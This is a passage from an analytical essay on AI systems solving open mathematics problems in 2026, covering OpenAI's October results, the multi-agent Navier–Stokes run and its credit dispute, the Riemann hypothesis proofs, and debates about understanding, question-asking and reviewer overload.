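| Problems with a published result | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
| Fully solved | about 234 of 372 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 of 372 | 27% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 of 372 | 21% |
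| Manuscripts with a Lean proof | 300 of 719 | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 | |
| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 | |

The fully solved problems make up about 6% of the 4,000. The special cases can still be important. For example, Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) lists a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, which leaves higher dimensions open. The remaining tenth of the results are presumably some other kind of progress.

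The 42% Lean share counts manuscripts, whereas most of the other rows count problems. One problem can have several manuscripts, so the share of problems may differ. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the claims coded in Lean matched the original problems.

A sign error led to the three withdrawals, which probably explain why Signal Desk counts 719 manuscripts instead of 722. Leech and colleagues consider the 14 repairs normal for mathematics at this level. But readers found all these errors within days, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, so there are probably others.

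Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45% doesn't refer to these 4,000 problems, so the same model could produce both rates. For example, if it solved 45% of 400 problems that suit it and 5% of 3,600 others, it would solve 180 from each group, or 360 of the 4,000 (9%). The 9% also includes partial results. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that the model got worse, and a mathematician couldn't use either one to estimate how likely the model is to solve some other problem.

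### What three hours of computing means

The three hours measure computing, not elapsed time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* converts the computing that the internal model used into hours of ChatGPT Pro, so that readers can compare it with a product they can buy. Leech and colleagues estimate that the three hours amount to between 1 million and 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), costing very roughly $100 to $1,000.

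The three hours for a typical October result could include several attempts running in parallel. In the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, roughly 150,000 tokens per agent per hour. At that speed, one agent would write about 440,000 tokens in three hours. The token estimate for a typical October result is between two and 45 times as high. This difference may mean that more than one agent was working, but it doesn't prove it, because different models write at different speeds.

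AI can also do far more thinking in an hour than a person can. Patel calculates in the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) that a person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to think through 130 billion tokens. That is about 32 million tokens a year, so a typical October result took the equivalent of 11 days to seven months of human work.

That is still very little time for a problem many people have spent years on, but it may be more than anyone had ever spent on an obscure one.

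The average also covers only the problems on which the model made progress. If a failed attempt took as much computing as a successful one, the model used about 32 Pro hours for every problem with a published result. Failed attempts may well have run longer, since a successful one can stop when it finds a proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many times the model tried the others.

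Some results also depended on work that their own three hours would not include. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether a computer program could correctly determine, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no program can do this relies on two other new results from the same release. A mathematician who had to prove those two results first would count that work as part of the job.

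The whole October effort, including the failures, may have used less computing than the Navier–Stokes run alone. If each of the 4,000 problems took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the total was between 4 billion and 80 billion, compared with 130 billion for the Navier–Stokes run.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Millennium Prize Problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents found a flow that breaks down in this way, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. A smooth outside force drives the flow, whose total energy stays finite.

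OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the agents worked. On September 1 the company started its new model on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The company divided them into groups, and each agent could message only members of its own group.

Different groups received different versions of the question. The official problem lists four statements, labeled A to D, and a proof of any one settles it. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth (A and B), while others tried to prove that they can break down (C and D). At least some of the agents were therefore trying to prove the correct answer from the start, regardless of what the model would have guessed on its own.

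OpenAI also gave the system some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of this Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. During the run, it also replaced the model with a version trained for longer.

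After some time, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that found the solution had received one of these prompts. Having ideas from other groups probably reduced the risk that all its members would overlook the same thing.

| Run | Agents | Time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical October result | usually 1 | 3 Pro hours | 3, if a Pro hour counts as one |
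| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | about 5,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | about 88 hours | up to 880,000 |

The last figure is a maximum because the group may not have had 10,000 agents throughout. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

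OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in this effort, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of that.

More than half of the tokens went to the other problems, and the agents solved none of the other Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI assigned so many agents to Navier–Stokes partly because the Euler result had made it look promising, so the number of agents doesn't measure how hard the problem was compared with the others.

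### What the extra agents added

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher whom Patel interviewed, works on multi-agent systems, but in Lin's Chinese translation of the interview, *OpenAI has just turned multi-agent into a product* (2026), he attributes less than 10% of the Navier–Stokes success to the use of many agents and most of the rest to a very strong general model. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), is also skeptical that running more agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do.

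Brown sees a team of agents mainly as a way to save time. A model usually does better the longer it thinks about a question, but people don't want to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can think at once, though they use more computing in total because no agent has seen everything the others have worked out. Xu's *88 hours equal one person thinking for 4,000 years*, another account of the interview, also mentions losses from repeated work and communication.

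OpenAI's system limits those losses with very simple rules. In most multi-agent systems, a coordinator assigns tasks to other agents, which report back and can't message each other. In OpenAI's, any agent in a group can send a message directly into another agent's working text. The company trained the agents to cooperate but did not assign them roles. According to Lin, they still developed hierarchies, including something like middle managers.

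OpenAI has measured the effect of adding agents only up to about 16. On some tests, four agents finished twice as fast as one, at twice the cost. That speedup is well below proportional and corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the growth equation, though Brown describes the gains as slightly below proportional. He says that the effect depends on the task, and that mathematics divides fairly well between agents.

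The choice of λ makes a very large difference for 10,000 agents. The table shows how long one agent would have needed to get the same result if λ stayed the same from one agent to 10,000.

| λ | Speed-up from 10,000 agents | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10 years |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 100 years |

If λ was 0.5, the extra agents brought the solution forward by a year but used 100 times as much computation. This would fit Brown's view, because the model would have solved the problem without them. If λ was close to 1, nobody would have waited for a single agent to finish, so it seems odd to give the other 9,999 less than a tenth of the credit.

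Nobody knows which row is right. Brown says that OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and that comparing 1,000 agents with 10,000 would be very expensive. A single agent might also never finish, for example if it loses track of its earlier work or keeps returning to the same bad idea.

Percentages of credit are also hard to interpret when a result needs two things. If a weaker model would have failed with 10,000 agents, and the strong model would have failed with one, then the result needed both the strong model and multiple agents.

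The October release is better evidence for Brown's view, since mostly single agents made progress on hundreds of problems. But none of those results solved a Millennium Prize Problem (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). Using many agents may therefore add little on most open problems but still be decisive on the hardest ones.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

People had told OpenAI where to look before its agents started work. Its researchers heard a rumor on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they began the effort the same day. The company gives both the rumor and the new model's strong performance as reasons for starting.

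Working with AI models, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. This is an important step toward the Navier–Stokes problem, but it didn't solve any Millennium Prize Problem, so the rumor was wrong.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned more than this. According to Scientific American, he believes that the company already had a team working on the problem and that, after hearing about the pair's progress, it turned to "forcing", a part of the official problem that people often ignored. He also alleges that OpenAI adopted the pair's method.

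The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins, telling reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. OpenAI's Euler result is also a different theorem, since it involves no outside force. But Scientific American reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair made it public, and that it contacted them on September 6, after finishing its proof, to offer a joint announcement. It recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It says it accessed no specific user data for this work. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule this out.

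Both sides therefore agree that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI. They disagree about whether the company knew the method, and OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Similar methods would be only weak evidence for Buckmaster's allegation, because statements C and D themselves allow an outside force. OpenAI says it had assigned both statements to groups of agents. Dated prompts could show when those groups started and whether anyone had told them to concentrate on the force, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

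Even the undisputed part of the rumor was valuable. Knowing which of the four statements to work on can save at most three-quarters of the effort of trying them all equally. But hearing that another team has succeeded also shows that the problem is within reach, which mathematicians hadn't known in about 90 years of work on Navier–Stokes. Without the rumor, OpenAI might have waited months before spending millions of dollars on the problem.

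This makes the run less informative about what the model would have done without outside help, but it doesn't mean that Alpöge and Buckmaster had done most of the work. Their result left out viscosity, which resists the kind of breakdown the agents had to produce.

### The two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The most celebrated October result is an exception to the three-hour average. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis, they are all on the center line, where the real part is 1/2.

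Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver along each edge of the strip, and these slivers narrow higher up. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the center line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

As a result, the estimate of how many primes lie below x can be wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^40, where there are about 10^38 primes, that allows an error of about 10^35. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10^20.

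The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked." In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said it had seemed like "complete science fiction". The proof comes with a Lean version whose statement is only nine lines long, so confirming that it states the right theorem is relatively easy.

But OpenAI says that the result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. That seems likely, although a different procedure could also mean more agents, more attempts or more human guidance. The paper is therefore strong evidence of what the model could do under some conditions, but not of what one agent can do in a few hours.

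In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeta function's zeros in the critical strip lie on its center line. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The Lean community certified the proof the day after Alpöge released it.

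The length of the proof is a poor measure of the effort behind it. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, and a second, posted five days later, had 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, which confirmed both versions.

Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to compare this proof with the October results. A mathematician may save a model months of computing by saying in one sentence that an approach won't work, and a model that can finish any promising approach may save the mathematician years. Neither the token count nor Alpöge's hours would account for both contributions.

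The October papers came mostly from single prompts, so they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert. The work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a strong mathematician and a strong model can get together. Alpöge's description of that work suggests that human judgment mattered more early on, when there were many possible approaches, than at the end.

### From August to October

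Around the beginning of August, OpenAI had released an earlier set of ten results from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It includes new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim that certain groups are uniquely determined by structures called von Neumann algebras. Comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how much the newer model improved on the earlier one.

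OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000, using a cheaper model's prices. This could mean $2,000 for all ten solutions or for each one, and Willison (2026) reads it as the price of each. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous Mastodon account, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. That would be a success rate of 2%, but OpenAI described the ten as a selection, so the model may have solved others that the company left out.

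If the rumor is right, and failures cost as much as successes, the costs compare as follows.

| Release | Problems tried | Published results | Cost per result, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 500 (rumor) | 10 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| October | about 4,000 | 372 | $1,000 to $11,000 |

The newer model appears to need about a tenth as much effort per result. But the August set contains only results that OpenAI chose to highlight, while the October set includes many special cases. OpenAI may also have picked easier problems in October.

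The rise from 2% to 9% could come from more attempts. If every problem had a 2% chance of being solved per attempt, five attempts at each would solve about 10% of them. In practice, some problems would have a much lower chance than others, so the older model would probably need many more than five attempts to reach 9%.

The combinatorics test from the previous section is a better comparison because OpenAI's internal models and Astra worked on the same problems, though perhaps not for the same length of time. The internal models solved ten problems that Astra had failed to solve.

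Xu also reports that Brown rates mathematical tasks by how long they take human mathematicians. The hardest tasks that models could manage went from grade-school questions that take people about five seconds to olympiad problems that take them about 100 minutes, with the time growing roughly tenfold each year. Based on that trend, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem around 2028.

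The Navier–Stokes result came about two years early. Either a sudden jump in the model's ability or the use of 10,000 agents would explain this. Patel suggests in the interview that large amounts of computing can show in advance what later models will do by themselves. If so, the Navier–Stokes run used attention to get a result that a single agent might have reached only with a future model.

### Separating breadth, effort and capability

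The runs differed in how many problems OpenAI tried, how much work it put into each, and how capable the model was. The table arranges the main runs by work per problem and model capability.

| Model | Little work per problem | Much more work per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No combinatorics problems solved in two hours each | Five of 68 hard Erdős problems, after repeated attempts |
| Later internal model | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems | Navier–Stokes, with about 10,000 agents |

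The four cases involved different problems, so comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of capability, and comparing columns doesn't isolate the effect of effort. The table only suggests that both helped. The most useful missing experiment would be to give 10,000 Astra agents the Navier–Stokes problem, with the same rumor and no other hints. At Astra's public prices, this would cost about $6.5 million if it used as many tokens as the original attempt.

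Breadth is the easiest of the three to assess. At a success rate of 9%, a company that tries 40 problems gets results on about four, and one that tries 4,000 gets results on about 370. The number of results in October therefore depended mostly on how many problems OpenAI tried. Work on unrelated problems involves little duplication, so another 4,000 problems of the same kind would probably yield about as many results.

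Trying many problems also makes it more likely that some of the results will be famous. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal. If OpenAI had tried only 100 of the 4,000 problems, chosen at random, it would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of those three.

But breadth can't explain why a single attempt solves a problem that people failed to solve after working on it for much longer. Greater capability is the natural explanation, as long as people really had worked on the problem and the attempt used less thinking than they did.

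The October results meet the second condition for any problem that has occupied several specialists for years, even if a Pro hour contains a lot of thinking. The Navier–Stokes result may not meet it. Patel's 4,000 years equal about 43 mathematicians working on nothing else since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, and mathematicians might have spent less time than that on the problem in total. On this measure, although the agents took only 88 hours, they didn't necessarily need better ideas per year of thinking than people had.

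Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company chose its 4,000 problems, which could weaken the case that capability mattered. If it favored neglected problems, or problems close to known methods, a weaker model might have done nearly as well. But according to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs include 90 of the top 500 on a list of open problems that AI ranked by importance. That is at least 18%, twice the overall rate.

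As with the harder Erdős problems, this counts against neglect as the main explanation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because AI systems may rank problems partly by how much has been written about them, and a large literature also gives a model more material to use.

The types of result also suggest that capability mattered. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most were general proofs, where a large search is less likely to help without a good idea of where to look. Earlier in the year, the most famous AI results had been counterexamples.

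The model also relied on people's earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with a related object from another field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work. Both papers appear in the model's solutions to two October problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

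The three hours don't include the years that Sauer, Braun and Alpert spent on those ideas, or the computing that trained the model on the mathematical literature, and a fair account of the total effort would include some of both. But other mathematicians could read the same papers and had not used them to solve these problems, so the earlier work can't by itself explain why the model succeeded. It may have succeeded because few people know both the trick and the two distant areas where it turned out to be useful. A model trained on papers about all three can connect them without bringing specialists together, so it has some of the advantages of a large and varied community even when it works alone.

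## What mathematics needs besides proofs

More famous mathematical problems have probably been solved in 2026 than in any other year. But if the real product of mathematics is understanding, as the Fields medalist Bill Thurston held, then the number of solved problems is the wrong measure of its productivity.

Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) gives the example of the four-color theorem, which is that any flat map can be colored with at most four colors so that neighboring countries have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a massive computer calculation, which caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the critics had little doubt about the theorem or the proof, but wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which the long calculation didn't help them do.

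Understanding can also grow without any new theorem. Thurston lists several ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of its graph, its rate of change and its best straight-line approximation. Someone who knows only the slope will struggle with a function of ten variables, whose graph can't be drawn, but the idea of approximation still works.

Mathematicians have often rewarded theorems anyway. Bessis describes an unwritten code in which definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. One of his favorites among his own theorems took only a few pages to prove, but it was hard to sense that something like it should be true and to find the right definitions to express it. Those definitions ended up in a 700-page book, but Bessis never submitted his paper on the theorem to a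 journal. His reputation came from a different paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

Thurston argued for the value of understanding in an essay more than 30 years ago, so mathematicians didn't discover it only once machines could prove theorems. An outsider could more fairly suspect the institutions Bessis describes of recognizing it that late, since they knew of Thurston's argument and kept hiring people for their theorems.

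### Choosing what to prove

In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that machines have been taking over mathematics from the bottom up for a century. Eminent mathematicians once spent roughly half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers now do. Software then took over much of the routine algebra. Proof is the next layer, and Ord places asking good questions and founding new fields above it.

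Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need a way to choose which statements to try, because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. If mathematics is written with 50 symbols and a line of a journal holds 60 of them, there are about 10^102 possible lines, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these lines are nonsense, but a machine that had processed a million strings every second since the Big Bang would still not have finished the ones 14 symbols long. A million such machines would get only three or four symbols further.

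So no realistic amount of attention can replace a sense of which questions are worth asking. Ord adds that recognizing a good question isn't enough either. Nobody has time to look at even a tiny fraction of the candidates, so a mathematician has to arrive at good questions without first listing the bad ones.

This shows that somebody needs the skill, but not that AI lacks it. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with length, and AI models find proofs without checking every possibility. Ord accepts this and says only that there was very little evidence either way.

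Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. But a question chosen at random contains just as many bits and takes no skill to produce, while the one-bit answer to the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to find either the question or the answer.

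Ord's historical argument is better. He points out that the main ideas behind curved spaces, fractals and geometry in four or more dimensions needed no advanced background. Someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet they took another 2,000 years to appear. Few people did mathematics for most of that time, so the delay may reflect a lack of attention as well as a lack of insight. The delay still suggests that proving theorems about familiar objects doesn't automatically lead to new ones.

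New fields may also become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. Ord thinks most of a field's best accessible theorems are proved within its first few decades. If AI can prove them in months, mathematicians will need new fields sooner. Creating new fields is one way to avoid the shortage of good open problems that Tao fears.

### Who decides what matters

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues instead that deciding what matters is a job for people, however good AI becomes. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance depends on how much mathematicians value them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians should value them differently. Braverman compares this to gold, since nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the day someone invented alchemy.

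Braverman's claim is about authority rather than skill. Braverman would want mathematicians to choose the questions even if an AI model learned to predict very accurately which ones they will care about. That is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that people will hold up research. A committee can choose among 20 promising directions in an afternoon if AI has already worked out what each would involve.

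Mathematicians also disagree about what they want, so it is unclear who would speak for them. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), written by participants in a workshop, reports that some of them wanted formal proofs to play a larger part in research and teaching, while others wanted the opposite. Some mathematicians care most about understanding, and others about applications, beauty or the sport of solving problems.

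Mathematicians' shared standards have changed before. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), the mathematician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad recalls the bitter arguments that began in the nineteenth century, when abstract definitions started to replace explicit calculation. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the writer of an abstract textbook to a pig in a beautiful garden. He feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century, but it did not. This is some reason to doubt predictions that AI will end mathematics, though in Siegel's day people on both sides of the argument still did the mathematics themselves.

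Avigad objects to equating "AI for mathematics" with asking AI to prove theorems. Tao makes a similar complaint in the lecture *Math 2.0* (2026), where he blames the current state of mathematics on too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems.

### Whether AI can learn to ask good questions

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reverses Ord's argument. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without any proven ability to ask powerful questions or start new fields, so it can evidently do a great deal without those abilities.

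This is true but hardly a disagreement, since people had already found the Navier–Stokes question and recognized its importance. Patel also agrees with Ord that inventing group theory or the Cartesian grid matters far more than knowing how many pairs of points can be one unit apart. The success shows that AI can go a long way on questions people have already asked. How much further it could go depends on how many good questions are left and whether AI can add new ones.

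One obstacle is that nobody has a good way to score a question. Developers can train a model on whether a proof is right or wrong, but the value of a good definition may take much longer to become clear. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a popular maker of mathematics videos, Patel and Sanderson discuss how long this took for group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

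For centuries mathematicians had looked for a formula to solve equations of degree five, like the ones they had for lower degrees. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that solving an equation depended on how certain expressions change when their letters are rearranged. For example, rearranging the letters in ab + cd gives only three different expressions: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. This makes it possible to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. No expression in five letters has only three or four versions, so equations of degree five can't be reduced in the same way.

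Lagrange never settled the question. About 50 years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois then developed Lagrange's idea about symmetry much further, but the French academy rejected his papers. Mathematicians took about a century from Lagrange's first insight to agree on the value of the theory. If we counted only solved problems, we would credit Abel for degree five and miss most of what made Galois important.

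Developers can't wait a century to find out whether a model deserves a reward, but mathematicians also judge ideas sooner than that. Students learn which questions are promising from their teachers and from what they read, and AI models train on much of the same literature. Developers could also try quicker signals, such as whether a new definition shortens many existing Lean proofs. That signal would miss some of the best ideas, including Lagrange's, which had no existing proofs to shorten, but it might still teach a model to produce more ordinary useful definitions.

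There is little public evidence from 2026 about whether AI can already do this, and it is mostly opinion. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), Litt wrote that AI "arguably" did worse than people at building theories and asking questions. Later that month, the computer scientist Amit Sahai wrote in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas". Both statements can be true, because a model can have a new idea while proving a theorem that somebody else proposed.

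The best evidence would be a definition or conjecture that came from an AI model and that mathematicians adopted and built on. Adoption takes time, so a lack of well-known examples by the end of 2026 would mean little. Sanderson doubts that any benchmark will settle the matter and would look for a change in how mathematicians talk, such as saying that a model helped them decide what to work on.

Ord and Litt draw different practical conclusions from the same uncertainty. Ord suggests that human mathematicians move up to asking questions and founding fields, where they still have an advantage. Litt thinks it is unwise to reorganize the profession around whatever AI currently does badly, because models improve faster than universities change. Ord's advice makes sense for a mathematician choosing a project this year, but a department planning the next 20 years has more reason to follow Litt's,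 and even Ord says that AI might take over the higher layers very quickly.

### More results than people can read

People have limited time to read the answers, no matter who asks the questions. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages and expects AI to speed up some much more than others.

| Stage | What AI changes, according to Tao |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Already much faster in many cases |
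| Checking it | Already much faster in many cases, through Lean and similar languages |
| Explaining it | Grammar is nearly flawless, but the text often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the new idea |
| Getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it | AI can filter out bad papers, but people still have to read the good ones |
| Working it into the standard theory and textbooks | The slowest stage, and the one AI helps least |

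If only the first stages speed up, unread proofs pile up before the later ones, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". The same 1/s limit applies as in a laboratory waiting for its experiments, except that here the wait is for readers. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to check and vouch for them.

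Until recently, mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of the other things they wanted from their work. Solving a hard problem usually took years, during which people developed techniques, trained students and explained ideas to each other. AI can produce a solution without these other benefits. Tao sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target.

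Journals and conferences have started to limit submissions. The website arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and on October 1 it limited each person to two submissions a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* calls the limit a stopgap. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. A cap per person does little if the growth comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. These totals cover every field, so they don't show how much of the growth is in mathematics.

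STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted stricter submission rules for 2027. Its committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under the authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Even so, the conference listed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 in previous years. Having three reviewers spend ten hours each on every paper would take about 25 person-years.

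The video shifts some work from readers to authors. Tao suggests a similar rule for publication in general, that nobody should publish a result its authors can't explain in a clear, expert-level talk, even if a computer has verified the proof. A live talk is probably a better test than a video, because an author who doesn't understand the result could read out an AI-written script but would have trouble answering questions.

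Another response is to train more readers. Sahai imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one extraordinary set of ideas from an AI system, with AI helping them to understand it. Braverman estimates that the United States has about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. If a different group of five spent a term on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, the work would take 1,860 people, equal to nearly a quarter of those mathematicians. Most of the results presumably don't deserve a whole term, but the release came from only one company.

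Many people can share this kind of work, but someone has to pay for it. Sahai makes the practical argument that society will need people who can judge unfamiliar technology. Suppose AI designs a huge fusion power plant based on new principles. A proof that the plant is safe holds only within a mathematical model, and someone has to judge whether the model matches the real plant. That is a good reason to have some people with this skill, but it doesn't establish how many we need or whether they need to understand results about prime numbers.

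Universities could also give academic credit for "motivated explanations", as Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof*. These explain how anyone would think of an idea. While a proof usually starts with definitions, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which contains many such explanations, and said that a Fields Medal had left him freer to take on such work.

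### Whether better explanations would remove the limit

Sahai considers the objection that AI will make each mathematician so much more effective that fewer will be needed. He answers that deep understanding takes time, and that people can only work at a pace they can sustain. This is true, but the time it takes can vary greatly. Thurston observed that one specialist could often explain an important new proof to another in a few minutes. The same proof would take an hour in a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper. In conversation, people can draw pictures, skip what the other person already knows and go back over whatever is unclear.

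AI proofs usually reach mathematicians as papers or code, the slow way. A model that could explain its proofs as well as a good colleague might therefore save readers a great deal of time. Shorter proofs help too. At ten seconds per line, reading the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take nearly 24 years of full-time work, while the shorter version would take about five weeks. (Hardly anyone would read either from start to finish, since a good summary is much more useful.)

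AI explanations may already be better than Tao's criticism suggests. He also reports the results of First Proof, a project in which experts judged the correctness and writing of AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, models available in May 2026 produced at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions.

But an explanation can be too smooth. Tao recalls struggling as a young mathematician with Jean Bourgain's papers, and says the struggle taught him how Bourgain thought. Awkward passages in a human paper often show where the author had trouble, and so where a reader should slow down. If a reader spends half their time on a proof decoding the text and the other half thinking through the ideas, a perfect explanation can at most double their speed.

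How much this matters depends on why people need to understand the results. One reason is to make further progress. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, treats mathematicians' expert knowledge as essential for using mathematics and for finding significant new questions. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. He blames the way mathematical institutions work, not a lack of ability in the AI.

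AI may not need people to understand a result before building on it, though. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem used two other new results from the same release, which mathematicians outside OpenAI had not yet had a chance to study. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the ideas in the October papers to find practical uses if and when mathematicians understand them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI. If AI can do both, its progress won't have to wait for people to understand its results.

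Thurston saw human understanding as the goal of mathematics, not just a step toward more theorems. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt imagines a machine that answers the questions mathematicians care about, explains the answers beautifully and asks deeper questions of its own. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine's answers would not by themselves give people understanding. Better explanations would let each person learn more in a lifetime, but on this view people would still have to do the learning.

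## What this implies for AI that does AI research

AI companies can use a training method without knowing why it works, as long as it produces better models. The slow spread of understanding that may hold back mathematics is therefore less of a problem in research on AI itself. Computing power is scarcer, and a company that wants AI to do this research can spend it in several ways:

- Run more copies of its model, which adds attention.
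- Let each copy think longer, which adds attention without adding agents that might repeat each other's work.
- Train a more capable model and run that instead.

A more capable model is often larger and costs more to run, so the same chips support fewer copies, or less thinking by each.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

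AI companies' choices suggest that they value greater ability over more copies. When training becomes more efficient, a company can offer the same ability more cheaply, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or build a better model, as it did with GPT-4. Forethought observes that developers get much more excited about better models. But developers also sell products, and their customers may value ability for reasons unrelated to research.

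### Returns to software research

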